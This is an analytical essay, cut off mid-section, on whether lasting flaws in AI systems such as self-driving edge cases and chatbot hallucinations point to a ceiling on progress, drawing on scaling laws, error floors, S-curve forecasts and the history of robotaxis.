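# Do persistent flaws show that AI progress has a ceiling?

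## The argument from lasting flaws to a limit on progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often become good at most of a task but keep failing at a small part of it. The errors that remain are residual flaws. Some have persisted despite years of work, and a number of journalists, engineers and scientists take this as a sign that AI progress has a ceiling, a level of performance that no amount of further effort can exceed. A ceiling may apply to one method of building AI, to the whole field, or only to the practical use of the technology. Much of the disagreement about lasting flaws arises because writers don't specify which of these they mean.

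One of the three most common examples is self-driving cars, which handle ordinary traffic well but still fail in edge cases, the rare situations their makers did not build or train them to handle. A car can drive for months without trouble and then fail at a flooded road or an oddly marked construction site.

Digital faces in film had a similar lasting flaw. For years, computer-made actors looked convincing in still pictures but wrong once they moved. The unease people feel at such almost-human figures is called the uncanny valley.

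The newest example is the chatbot. It runs on a language model, an AI system that learns to predict text. Chatbots answer fluently but sometimes state falsehoods as fact, an error known as a hallucination.

### From a flaw to a ceiling

People who reason from such flaws to a limit seldom write out every step. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The system is good at most of its task, but it has flaw F.
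2. F has survived repeated efforts to remove it.
3. So F is built in: it comes from the way the system works, and more effort will not remove it.
4. So the system's ability cannot pass a certain level.

The first two lines are observations, but the first problem is the word "survived", because a kind of error can survive while its rate falls sharply. Suppose a system fails once in 100 uses and, a few years later, once in 1,000. Engineers would say it has gained a nine, since its reliability has risen from 99% to 99.9%. If daily use has also grown from 10,000 to a million, failures have risen from 100 a day to 1,000, and there are ten times as many examples to collect. A steady supply of examples is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is built in. A failure rate that stayed the same despite heavy and varied efforts to reduce it would be much better evidence, though it would show only that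 the remedies people had tried didn't work.

Some critics reach the third line without relying on the second. In *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…*, O'Brien (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender on hallucination, "This isn't fixable." ChatGPT was less than a year old, so there was no long record of failed repairs to cite. Bender argued from the design. A language model repeatedly picks a plausible next word, and nothing in that procedure aims at truth, so when the output is correct, it is correct "by chance". Bender granted that developers might tune a model to be right more often, but said failures would remain, probably in obscure places where readers are less likely to notice them. This argument is stronger than one based on a flaw's age because it offers a cause, but it depends on that cause being correctly described. If training can reward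 a model for correct answers or for expressing uncertainty, then "picks a plausible next word" no longer fully describes the model.

A built-in flaw caps ability only if nobody can work around it and the tasks people care about cannot tolerate it, a premise that usually goes unstated. Bender tied the problem to particular uses when she told O'Brien it was "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". Spell checkers and autocomplete use the same sort of word prediction, and their mistakes do little harm. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, a company that sells AI writing tools to marketers, even called hallucinations "an added bonus", since customers got ideas from them. The same flaw may rule out a medical adviser but not an advertising assistant, so it limits some uses but hardly limits the technology itself.

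### Four conclusions that people run together

The phrase "cannot pass a certain level" can mean at least four different things, so even a reader who accepts all four lines still has to ask which one is meant.

| Conclusion | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors will never reach zero | Some failures remain at every level of effort | A system that never fails, however long the test |
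| Progress will be slow | Each further cut in errors takes much more effort or time | Several nines gained quickly at a steady cost |
| This method will stop | One way of building AI has a ceiling | The same method passing the supposed level |
| The whole field will stop | Every method has a ceiling, including methods that nobody has invented | Any method passing that level |

The claim that errors never reach zero is the easiest to defend and has the fewest consequences. A failure rate that halves every year never reaches zero, but after ten years it is about a thousandth of what it was, which adds three nines of reliability. People who sell the technology accept that some errors will remain. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, told O'Brien in 2023 that "there will be some rate" at which a model predicts wrongly.

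In a slow tail, errors keep falling, but each further reduction takes much more effort or time. A plateau is a period in which measured performance stops improving, whether or not a ceiling causes it. On a chart of a few years' results, a slow tail can look like a plateau, and a plateau can look like a ceiling. Confusing them is probably the most common way people go from correctly observing that further progress is difficult to wrongly concluding that it is impossible.

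Understanding one method may be enough to show that it will stop improving. Showing that the whole field will stop would require ruling out every alternative, and a flaw in today's systems is weak evidence about systems that work differently.

### What people conclude from the same flaws

In June 2026 the journalist Bob Sullivan discussed a recall by the robotaxi company Waymo in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash into the Plateau Effect*. About 4,000 of Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones on highways, and some had driven past signs that closed a ramp. Sullivan predicted that AI would follow the same pattern as software, where finding the last 1% of the bugs can take longer than finding the first 99%, and some bugs never turn up.

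He anticipated the reply that there are only so many exceptions on the roads and that millions of miles of data will cover them. He answered that people will keep producing weird conditions for as long as there are people. If so, errors will never reach zero, but they could still keep falling, because the new oddities may become ever rarer or be similar enough to old ones for a car to handle.

Sullivan likened the whole pattern to a curve on which you "approach…but never reach…a limit". This describes a ceiling only if the limit is well short of perfection. Otherwise, progress just slows as it nears perfection. His forecast fits this milder reading, since he expects that a Tesla driving itself will not handle a loose dog on the highway better than a sensible human "for a long time", though it may already beat a teenager looking at a phone. His software comparison fits it too, because programs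 have always shipped with undiscovered bugs, and programmers have still written more capable ones.

A month earlier, Waymo had issued another recall after floodwater swept away one of its cars in San Antonio. Eschaton's *edge cases* (2026), a blog post prompted by that recall, made a more careful argument. It denied that such events make robotaxis impossible and conceded that they "work better than I had thought they would", but complained that driving remains far from solved "without constant active updates and intervention". This complaint is about the work needed to keep the system good, and it could be true of a service that improves every year.

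Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the flexibility and resourcefulness of a human mind. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged that the field of AI was "stuck on precisely the same challenges" as before: reliability and unusual circumstances. He listed driverless cars, automated radiologists and all-purpose digital agents as products that companies had demonstrated but never delivered.

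Marcus also proposed a cause for the flaws. He described a Tesla on autopilot that had headed straight for a worker carrying a stop sign in the road. The car could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but it failed on the combination. Marcus took this to show that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on data, picks up patterns that are "superficial not conceptual", and that more data of the same kind would not supply the missing concept.

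His conclusion was still about a method. "Machines may someday be as smart as people and perhaps even smarter," he wrote in Scientific American, and he described the field as trapped in a "local minimum", a mathematical term for a point that is lower than everything near it, though there may be lower points farther away. He thought the way out was basic research into systems that learn and reason at the same time.

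Part of that article has aged badly. Marcus listed driverless cars among the products that had not been delivered, but four years later Sullivan was complaining about thousands of them already in service. Marcus had also warned that investment would dry up if the core problems stayed unsolved. In a later post, *26 months of ridicule and failure*, he insisted that "reliability is still a dream" despite the tens of billions of dollars invested since, so by his own account investment continued while the problems remained.

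Marcus makes only the narrower claim about method. In December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argued that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, but that AGI could. Yann LeCun, who helped found modern neural network research, takes a similar position. NYU (2026) summarised his warning that the industry's reliance on language models leads toward a "dead end" and his call for other designs that better understand the physical world.

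Ilya Sutskever drew a much weaker conclusion from self-driving cars. In March 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a Tesla "looks like it does everything" but still has a long way to go in reliability. He thought language models might be in a similar place and needed "some more work". Patel then asked what the reason would be if the models had produced little economic value by 2030. Sutskever said it would be poor reliability, because answers are worth much less if people have to double-check every one, but he did not expect this to happen. He accepted that a remaining flaw could limit practical use, but he regarded this one as work still to be done.

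By November 2025 Sutskever had become more doubtful about the method. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said current approaches will "go some distance and then peter out" because the models generalise far worse than people do, meaning they carry over less of what they learn to new situations. He still put human-like learners 5 to 20 years away, because he took people's quick, robust learning as proof "that it can be done". That is a reason to doubt a field-wide ceiling, though he allowed that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make such learning harder to copy.

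When people lack a flaw that AI systems have, their example is good evidence that the flaw does not limit every possible machine, but it does not show when AI systems might overcome it. The human example shows less about flaws that people share. Human drivers also crash, so they show only that machines could achieve a human crash rate.

Whether a human rate is enough depends on the task. *Synthetic humans*, from the film-technology site RedShark News, compares digital actors with self-driving cars and finds that the last stretch is hard for both. Developers solve the easy problems first, so the remaining ones are harder on average, such as a road sign behind an overgrown tree, the intentions of a child at the kerb, or the tiny gestures that make a moving face look alive. RedShark News says that a car has to drive better than a human, while a digital actor has to fool one. The site guesses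 that convincing digital people may take a thousandfold increase in computing power, and notes that computing power grows by about that much every ten years, so this growth alone may be enough. It therefore accepts that the flaw has lasted and that the end is the hardest part, but still expects the flaw to be fixed. The weak point is that the site offers no measurement of how much realism improves with computing power.

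### The opposite mistake

A stronger version of that hope is that every flaw disappears with scale, meaning larger models, more data and more computing power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a serious case for this belief to Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, in February 2026. He has held since 2017 that clever new methods matter little and that progress depends on only a few things, chiefly the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working as everything else grows.

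Amodei supported this with the example of GPT-1, an early OpenAI model that learned from a narrow body of fiction and handled other kinds of text poorly. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from a wide range of internet text, and the weakness shrank, even though a critic of GPT-1 could have called it built in. Amodei recalled that the model could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices without having seen that exercise before.

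Patel's own interviews contain another case. In 2023 he told Sutskever that language models seemed bad at multi-step reasoning, and Sutskever replied that better models and dedicated training would fix it. By late 2025 Patel treated it as obvious that models beat the average person at mathematics and coding. Dedicated training was part of that remedy, so the improvement was not due to scale alone.

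It is a mistake to infer from "scale has removed many flaws" that "scale will remove this one, and soon". Amodei does not go that far. He told Patel that he was least sure about work whose quality is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Others have been less careful about dates. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, guessed that it would take "a year and a half, two years" to make hallucination much less of a problem. O'Brien reported him as saying that people would no longer talk about it after that. People still discuss hallucination, though the two years ended in the summer of 2025.

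Speech technology went through this earlier. Pieraccini (2026), who worked in the field, recalls in *The AI Illusion* that many specialists in the 1990s believed natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and that they repeated the forecast every year for decades. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". A sceptic in 1995 would have been right that the methods of the day would never get there, but wrong to conclude that machines never would.

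## Why the last errors take longest, and when a floor can be seen

A flaw can survive years of effort because it has stopped shrinking, or because it is still shrinking but slowly. One formula describes both cases:

error = c + A × n^(−a)

Here n is the total effort so far, measured in units such as miles of test driving or words of training text. The constant c is the error floor, the error rate that would remain with unlimited data, computing power and effort. The constant A is the removable part of the error at the start, when n is 1, and the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks. When c is zero, the formula is a power law, meaning that error falls by a fixed factor each time effort grows by a fixed factor.

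### What a nine costs

If there is no floor, cutting failures tenfold (adding a "nine" of reliability) takes 10^(1/a) times the effort. With a = 0.5, that is 100 times the effort, which takes 3.3 years to reach if effort grows fourfold every year. With a = 0.1, it is ten billion times the effort, which takes 16.6 years at the same rate of growth.

| Exponent a | Effort needed for one more nine | Years, if effort grows fourfold a year |
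|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 3.3 |
| 0.33 | about 1,000 times | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 10^10 times | 16.6 |
| 0.05 | 10^20 times | 33.2 |

On the curve with a = 0.1, if effort grew a thousandfold over five years, errors would only halve. That looks much like a ceiling, although the curve has none. In practice, though, cutting errors tenfold to gain another nine of reliability would take ten billion times the effort. Nobody can multiply spending by that much, so the money would run out long before then unless each unit of effort became far cheaper.

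Engineers have a more optimistic rule of thumb. The Technium's *The March of Nines*, an essay on reliability in industries such as silicon wafers and web hosting, reports a workplace saying that each nine takes just as much work as the one before. By that rule, the third nine takes as much work as the first, whereas on the power law with a = 0.5 it takes 10,000 times as much. The essay also gives a more pessimistic version, in which each nine takes ten times the work of the last. That is a power law with a = 1, and the work still grows more slowly than with a = 0.5, where each nine takes 100 times the work of the last.

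The Technium attributes the extra effort to the need to change methods. A web host cannot get from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime by doing more of what it already does; it needs new equipment, new monitoring and a new way of organising the work. If so, the saying and the power law may both be right about different things. Progress with each method slows along its own curve, and engineers keep adding nines by switching to another method. A forecast that extends one method's curve will leave out the gains from switching.

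### A long list of rare cases

Progress on the last errors can easily be slow when failures have many different causes, most of them rare. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed this with two imaginary fleets of self-driving cars. Both meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

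Suppose each fleet now drives a billion test miles, which Koopman equated with about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and engineers fix every kind of surprise that appears. The first fleet meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second fleet meets about 1,000 surprises, nearly all different, but these cover only 1% of the list, so about 99,000 kinds remain. Its average distance between surprises rises from a million miles to 1.01 million.

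Koopman called this the "heavy tail testing ceiling". It limits one method, which is to drive until something fails and then fix it. Even that method could keep making progress, so this isn't a ceiling in the strict sense. The second fleet would have seen 90% of the kinds of failure after about 230 billion miles, and 99% after another 230 billion. Each further nine would take the same number of miles, as on the engineers' curve, but that is more than anyone could drive.

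Before the repairs begin, the two fleets have the same failure rate, but a log of the surprises would distinguish them. About four of the first fleet's first 30 surprises would be repeats, while almost certainly none of the second fleet's would be. A long run of failures with no repeats therefore suggests that fixing them one at a time will not reduce the failure rate much.

Real roads presumably mix common surprises with rare ones, though Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Testing removes the common kinds first, so the failure rate drops quickly and then ever more slowly. Suppose the kinds are ranked from most to least common, and the frequency of the i-th kind is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. Once a system can handle the m most common kinds, the remaining error is proportional to m^(−(α−1)). If effort means the number of kinds learned, this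 is a power law with exponent α − 1. The exponent is 0.5 when α is 1.5, but only 0.1 when α is 1.1, because the frequencies fall off more slowly.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this relation on small artificial networks. When a network learned only the most frequent features of its data, its error fell with an exponent close to α − 1. Words in human text have an α of about 1, so the error of a system that learns this way would fall very slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found a tail of this sort in real language models. It examined whether the uncertainty in a model's own writing matches the model's success at predicting human writing. On text, the mismatch shrank with model size at an exponent of only about 0.05, so the larger models were almost as far off as the smaller ones.

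Language models seem to avoid most of this problem in their main task, predicting text. Liu and colleagues found that the models store far more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. In artificial networks that did the same, error fell in inverse proportion to the network's width across a wide range of patterns in how often features occurred. A long list of rare cases slows progress most when a system has to learn them one at a time.

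The same condition holds for Koopman's second fleet, where each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fell into 1,000 families, and that fixing one kind fixed its whole family. A billion test miles would then remove about 63% of the danger, and the fleet would go 2.7 million miles between surprises. A blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, recommends a similar approach, generalising from observed road data to whole classes of unusual situations. It also recommends building cars that can detect a surprise and stay safe during it.

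### Two curves that separate late

These examples had no floor. When there is one, it can stay hidden for a long time. For example, two technologies might both start with an error rate of 20%. The first technology's error rate, in percent, follows 2 + 18n^(−0.5), so it can never fall below 2%. The second's follows 20n^(−0.36) and has no floor.

| Effort n | Error with a 2% floor | Error without a floor |
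|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Up to n = 100, the curves stay within about a percentage point of each other. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance moves an error rate near 10% by about that much, so data up to n = 100 could fit either curve. By n = 10,000, the technology with the floor makes three times as many errors as the other. If effort grows fourfold a year, getting from n = 100 to n = 10,000 takes 3.3 years.

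On a chart with logarithmic scales, a pure power law is a straight line, and a bend is the sign of a floor. The second technology's slope stays constant at 0.36. The first technology's slope starts at 0.45 and shrinks to 0.24 at n = 100 and 0.04 at n = 10,000.

A bend in the curve does not by itself prove a floor, because curvature within a short range of data, or a system that learns part of its task late, can hide where the curve is heading (Wang 2026, *Coupled Scaling*). Wang says a genuine floor may contain structure that a given design cannot represent, noise in the data, and error that persists in what the design can represent. Only the noise would limit every method. In Wang's idealised model, changing the order in which a system learns affects how fast it approaches the floor, while changing its design can change the floor itself. A floor in one system's results may therefore come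 from its design. If several systems of very different design level off at the same height, the data are a more likely cause.

### The floor in predicting text

Researchers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and they measure its prediction error with a score called the loss. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as models, data and computing power grow. The best known, the Chinchilla law of 2022, adds together a power law for model size, another for data, and a constant called the irreducible error, which remains however large the model and dataset become.

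Such a law's predictions depend heavily on its fitted exponents. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), the original exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and a later statistical reanalysis gave 0.35 and 0.37. Cutting the data-related part of the loss tenfold takes about 3,700 times as much text if the data exponent is 0.28, but about 500 times as much if it is 0.37.

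The constant may reflect uncertainty in language itself. For example, no reader can know whether a writer's next word will be "big" or "large". Liu and colleagues suggested this as a possible explanation after they extrapolated the losses of real language models to infinite width and got a result above zero.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses this idea to derive a ceiling for any task that a model performs by generating text. The derivation doesn't require a record of past errors. The ceiling depends on what share of the uncertainty about the right output even a perfect reader could resolve from the input. A model receives only the input, so it cannot supply information that the input lacks. The ceiling therefore applies to models of every design and size, as long as the input stays the same.

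For formal proofs, arithmetic and programs with a complete specification, the input determines the answer, so the ceiling is perfect accuracy. A medical diagnosis from a short description has a lower ceiling, but more tests would raise it. Letting a model look up documents or use tools also raises the ceiling. Majumdar finds a permanent gap only where correctness depends on taste or on the reader, as in creative writing. Human writers face that gap too, so it is hard to count it as a flaw in the model.

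Majumdar also compared published test scores, which support the scheme only loosely. On mathematics tests where the top five models scored about the same, the top scores were near perfect. On most writing tests, the top five also scored about the same, but well below the maximum. A shared training method or a faulty answer key could produce such similar scores just as well as a true ceiling could.

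Even a floor that comes from the data can turn out to be lower than it looked. Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of an English text, and inferred that their uncertainty levelled off once they had seen about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran the same test on four language models. On web text, the uncertainty was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. On poems it did seem to level off, though the researchers could not tell whether the cause was poetry or the models' training. For ordinary prose, Shannon's plateau seems to have reflected how little text his participants could see.

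A floor would be easier to recognise if researchers knew the exponent in advance, because they could not then mistake a bend in the curve for a different exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) takes a step towards this by deriving the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as the context grows, and how quickly the correlation between words weakens with distance.

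### A "wall" that is a slow tail

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, used scaling laws to argue that bringing language models up to scientific standards of reliability is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They took their exponents from OpenAI's 2020 measurements: 0.075 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computing power. They pointed out that even with an exponent of 0.1, higher than any of these, cutting error tenfold takes 10^10 times the resources. At 0.05 it takes 10^20 times. They compared this with Monte Carlo simulation, a technique based on random sampling that scientists already find slow. Its exponent is 0.5, so the same cut in error takes only 100 times the resources.

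Coveney and Succi argued that the last errors shrink so slowly, and at such expense, that practical use is limited. Despite their paper's title, they did not find a ceiling. They took a wall to mean that extra resources make the results worse, and they granted that the scaling exponents had stayed positive. They called the debate over whether scaling will hit a wall "comparatively marginal".

They also acknowledged that loss is only a "pseudo-metric", since a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and said loss is an even poorer measure of those models' performance. An exponent of 0.05 for loss therefore does not measure how fast wrong answers disappear.

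In a follow-up, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) answered two criticisms. One was that nobody trains a language model to reach zero loss. They replied that efficiency still matters, and that at an exponent of 0.1, even halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources.

The other criticism was that the 2020 exponents come from a formula without a constant for the floor. Adding one, as the Chinchilla law does, raises the exponent for the removable part to about 1/3, so a tenfold cut in that part takes about 1,000 times the resources instead of ten billion times. Progress looks faster with a floor because the same flattening data can be fitted by either a very slow approach to zero or a fairly quick approach to something above zero.

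Succi and colleagues accepted that a floor may exist but denied that this helps the case for scaling. If the floor is just 1% of the starting loss, it is larger than the removable part once n passes about a million, and after that the total loss barely falls. They also offered a theory of why exponents are small, in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions in the data. Data with more than 40 such dimensions would then have an exponent below 0.1.

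The arithmetic about the floor is correct, but it applies to the total loss. If the floor exists because other people's sentences are unpredictable, nobody needs to remove it, and the part that training can remove still shrinks at the faster rate. The reply would succeed if the floor contained mistakes that matter to users, but we can't determine whether it does from a curve of total loss. Liu and colleagues also warn that models with the same loss may differ in abilities such as reasoning.

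### An S-curve fitted too early

A ceiling can also appear as an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises exponentially at first, is steepest at an inflection point, and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to measurements by the research group METR. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It had found exponential growth in time horizons since 2019. Using 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, Ge and colleagues found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the date on their paper, 9 February 2026.

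Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the method of comparison favours the S-curve, as they acknowledged. They minimised errors in the horizons, so the few longest horizons dominated the fit. METR used logarithms, which give a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues also tested their curve only on data they had used to fit it. They said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible.

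An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so their curve implies a ceiling we can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two months after the inflection date. A curve that passes near that point must level off below about four and a half hours, twice GPT-5's horizon.

METR had published a result for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the list of 15 does not include it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put that model at about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and was estimated at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the implied ceiling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November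 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. Still, the evidence that the trend had not flattened is stronger than the evidence for any single horizon.

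METR explains that such fits go wrong because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential. With data from that side alone, small differences produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning final levels. This is the same problem as with the two error curves, but with growth instead of decline.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. The basic curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was forecast to reach its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. The rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is evidence against that timing.

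The forecast was conditional on no new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Unless someone specifies beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, any further growth can be attributed to one, which makes the model very hard to refute. The model does describe well how a field can have no visible ceiling even though each of its methods has one. Ge and colleagues proved that when S-curves multiply and their inflection points are spread out, the product keeps growing until the last curve levels off.

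### Guessing how long a trend will last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander made a mock hall of fame for plateaus that forecasters announced too soon. He gave the first fit by Ge and colleagues top place. The other entries were United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off and yearly forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to slow. Alexander agreed that every exponential must end, but denied that it tends to end just when somebody analyses it.

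The list is biased because Alexander picked it to illustrate one kind of mistake. It shows that people do declare plateaus too early, but not how often. He did include one true plateau, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. By his account, the last type of engine had reached its ceiling, and a better one had too little practical use for anyone to pay for it.

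For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which means expecting a process to continue for about as long as it already has. In his example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt within the next hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to. If AI's current run is counted from 2019, the law gives about seven more years, and a 22% chance that the run ends within two.

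If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). Here that is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. By the same formula, half of such trends would end within seven years, so seven is the median. Alexander wrote that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but the average is infinite because some trends would go on for so long.

The rule assumes that the observer comes across the trend at a random moment in its life, but people usually ask about ceilings when progress has become spectacular or seems to be faltering. The rule also gives its longest forecast just before a trend ends, which is when the forecast is most wrong.

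The choice of starting date matters even more. If the trend began with GPT-1, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2017, the chance that it ends within two years is 18%. If it began in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the trend is only about two years old and the chance is about 50%. Both dates are defensible, because GPT-1 began the field's current run and the first reasoning model began a method.

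Lindy's law also applies to flaws, so a kind of error that has lasted ten years can be expected to last about ten more. This is compatible with seven more years of rapid progress, if the error keeps getting rarer. The rule is most useful for assigning the burden of proof. Someone who expects progress to stop soon should either describe the process that will stop it, as an engineer could for a type of engine, or accept the default expectation that it will continue.

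### How much a lasting flaw should change a forecast

Probability theory can measure how strongly a flaw's survival suggests a ceiling. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that a method has a ceiling and an 80% chance that its errors are still declining, but slowly. If there is a ceiling, the flaw will certainly still be there in a few years. If the errors are declining slowly, the flaw will probably still be there too, say with an 80% chance, because errors take so long to become too rare to notice. Seeing the flaw survive should therefore raise the observer's estimate of a ceiling only from 20% to about 24%.

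If the flaw is still there years later, the observer can multiply the prior probability of each explanation by the chance that the flaw would last this long under it. This gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for a ceiling and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a slow tail. The new probability of a ceiling is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.64), or about 24%, up four percentage points. Checking again a year later would change it even less, because a flaw that has lasted this long in a slow tail will very likely last another year.

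The observer learns far more by measuring the failure rate. Suppose it stayed flat while effort grew a hundredfold, and the chance of that was 0.7 under a ceiling but only 0.05 under a slow tail, where errors should have kept falling. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities of 20% and 80% gives weights of 0.14 and 0.04, so the probability of a ceiling on that method rises from 20% to 78%.

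## Self-driving cars and rare situations

Self-driving cars are a good test of whether rare situations put a ceiling on AI progress. Companies have worked on them since 2009 or earlier and must report crashes to the US government, and their crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. People often confuse two measures of progress: how often a car crashes on the roads where it operates, and how many kinds of road, weather and event it can handle.

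### The missed dates

Between 2015 and 2017, Google, Tesla, Ford and General Motors set target dates for self-driving cars, and all four missed them. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, told a TED audience that his eldest son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team meant to make sure he wouldn't need one. That December Elon Musk told Fortune that Tesla would reach complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel or pedals for 2021, and in 2017 General Motors planned to start a robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019.

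Google's project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The first service came only about a year after Urmson's date, but growth took far longer than planned. In 2018 Waymo expected to have up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis within two years of the start of production. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's whole fleet had 4,488 cars when the company recalled it in November 2026.

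By about 2020, optimism about self-driving cars had faded. Ford's chief executive had admitted that the company overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. Starsky Robotics, a start-up that had run a truck on a Florida highway with nobody in it, closed early that year. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, explained why in an essay called *The End of Starsky Robotics*.

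He blamed supervised machine learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. Investors had expected its performance to improve exponentially, he wrote, but the cost of improving it grew exponentially instead. The better a model becomes, the harder it is to find situations it still gets wrong, and the more accurate the data must be to teach it anything.

Seltz-Axmacher drew progress as an S-curve and asked where human-level driving lay on it. If it was low on the curve, the leading companies only had to prove that their cars were safe, but he knew nobody who still believed that. If it was somewhat higher, the richest companies could reach it by spending billions more. If it was above the flat top of the curve, no existing technology could reach it, and he thought this was what people really meant when they said autonomy was ten years away.

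That last possibility is a ceiling on a method, and later events count against it, at least for city streets in places without snow. Waymo opened its Phoenix service seven months after the essay, and its cars now crash much less often than people do. A defender of the essay could reply that the methods have changed since 2020, so today's cars may be on a different curve. The essay's account of rising costs has held up better. Starsky had also never planned to do without people, since drivers in an office remotely steered its trucks on the streets between depot and highway.

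### From a perfect ride to a product

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022, described the delay in an October 2025 interview with Patel. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo had taken him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought a product must be close, but it took about another decade.

He explains that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He said the team got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. He expects the gap between demonstration and product to be widest where failures have serious consequences, as in driving, and he did not regard self-driving as finished.

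A perfect ride is little evidence that a self-driving car is safe. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, on average, will still complete a ten-mile ride without one about 90% of the time. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates are in a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles. If every dangerous mistake led to such a crash, the car would have to become 2,650 times as reliable to match human drivers, which is about 3.4 nines. At Karpathy's pace of two or three nines in five years, that would take six to nine years.

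The match with the actual delay is partly luck, since Karpathy did not say what he was counting and most mistakes hurt nobody. But his account explains how people who had seen a car drive well could be wrong by a decade even though nothing had blocked progress. In his account, the remaining errors take a long time to remove, but less time than they would under a power law.

### How many miles it takes to show a death rate

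Companies may need years to prove that even a very safe self-driving car is safe. In 2016 RAND, a research institute, examined whether test driving could provide that proof. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

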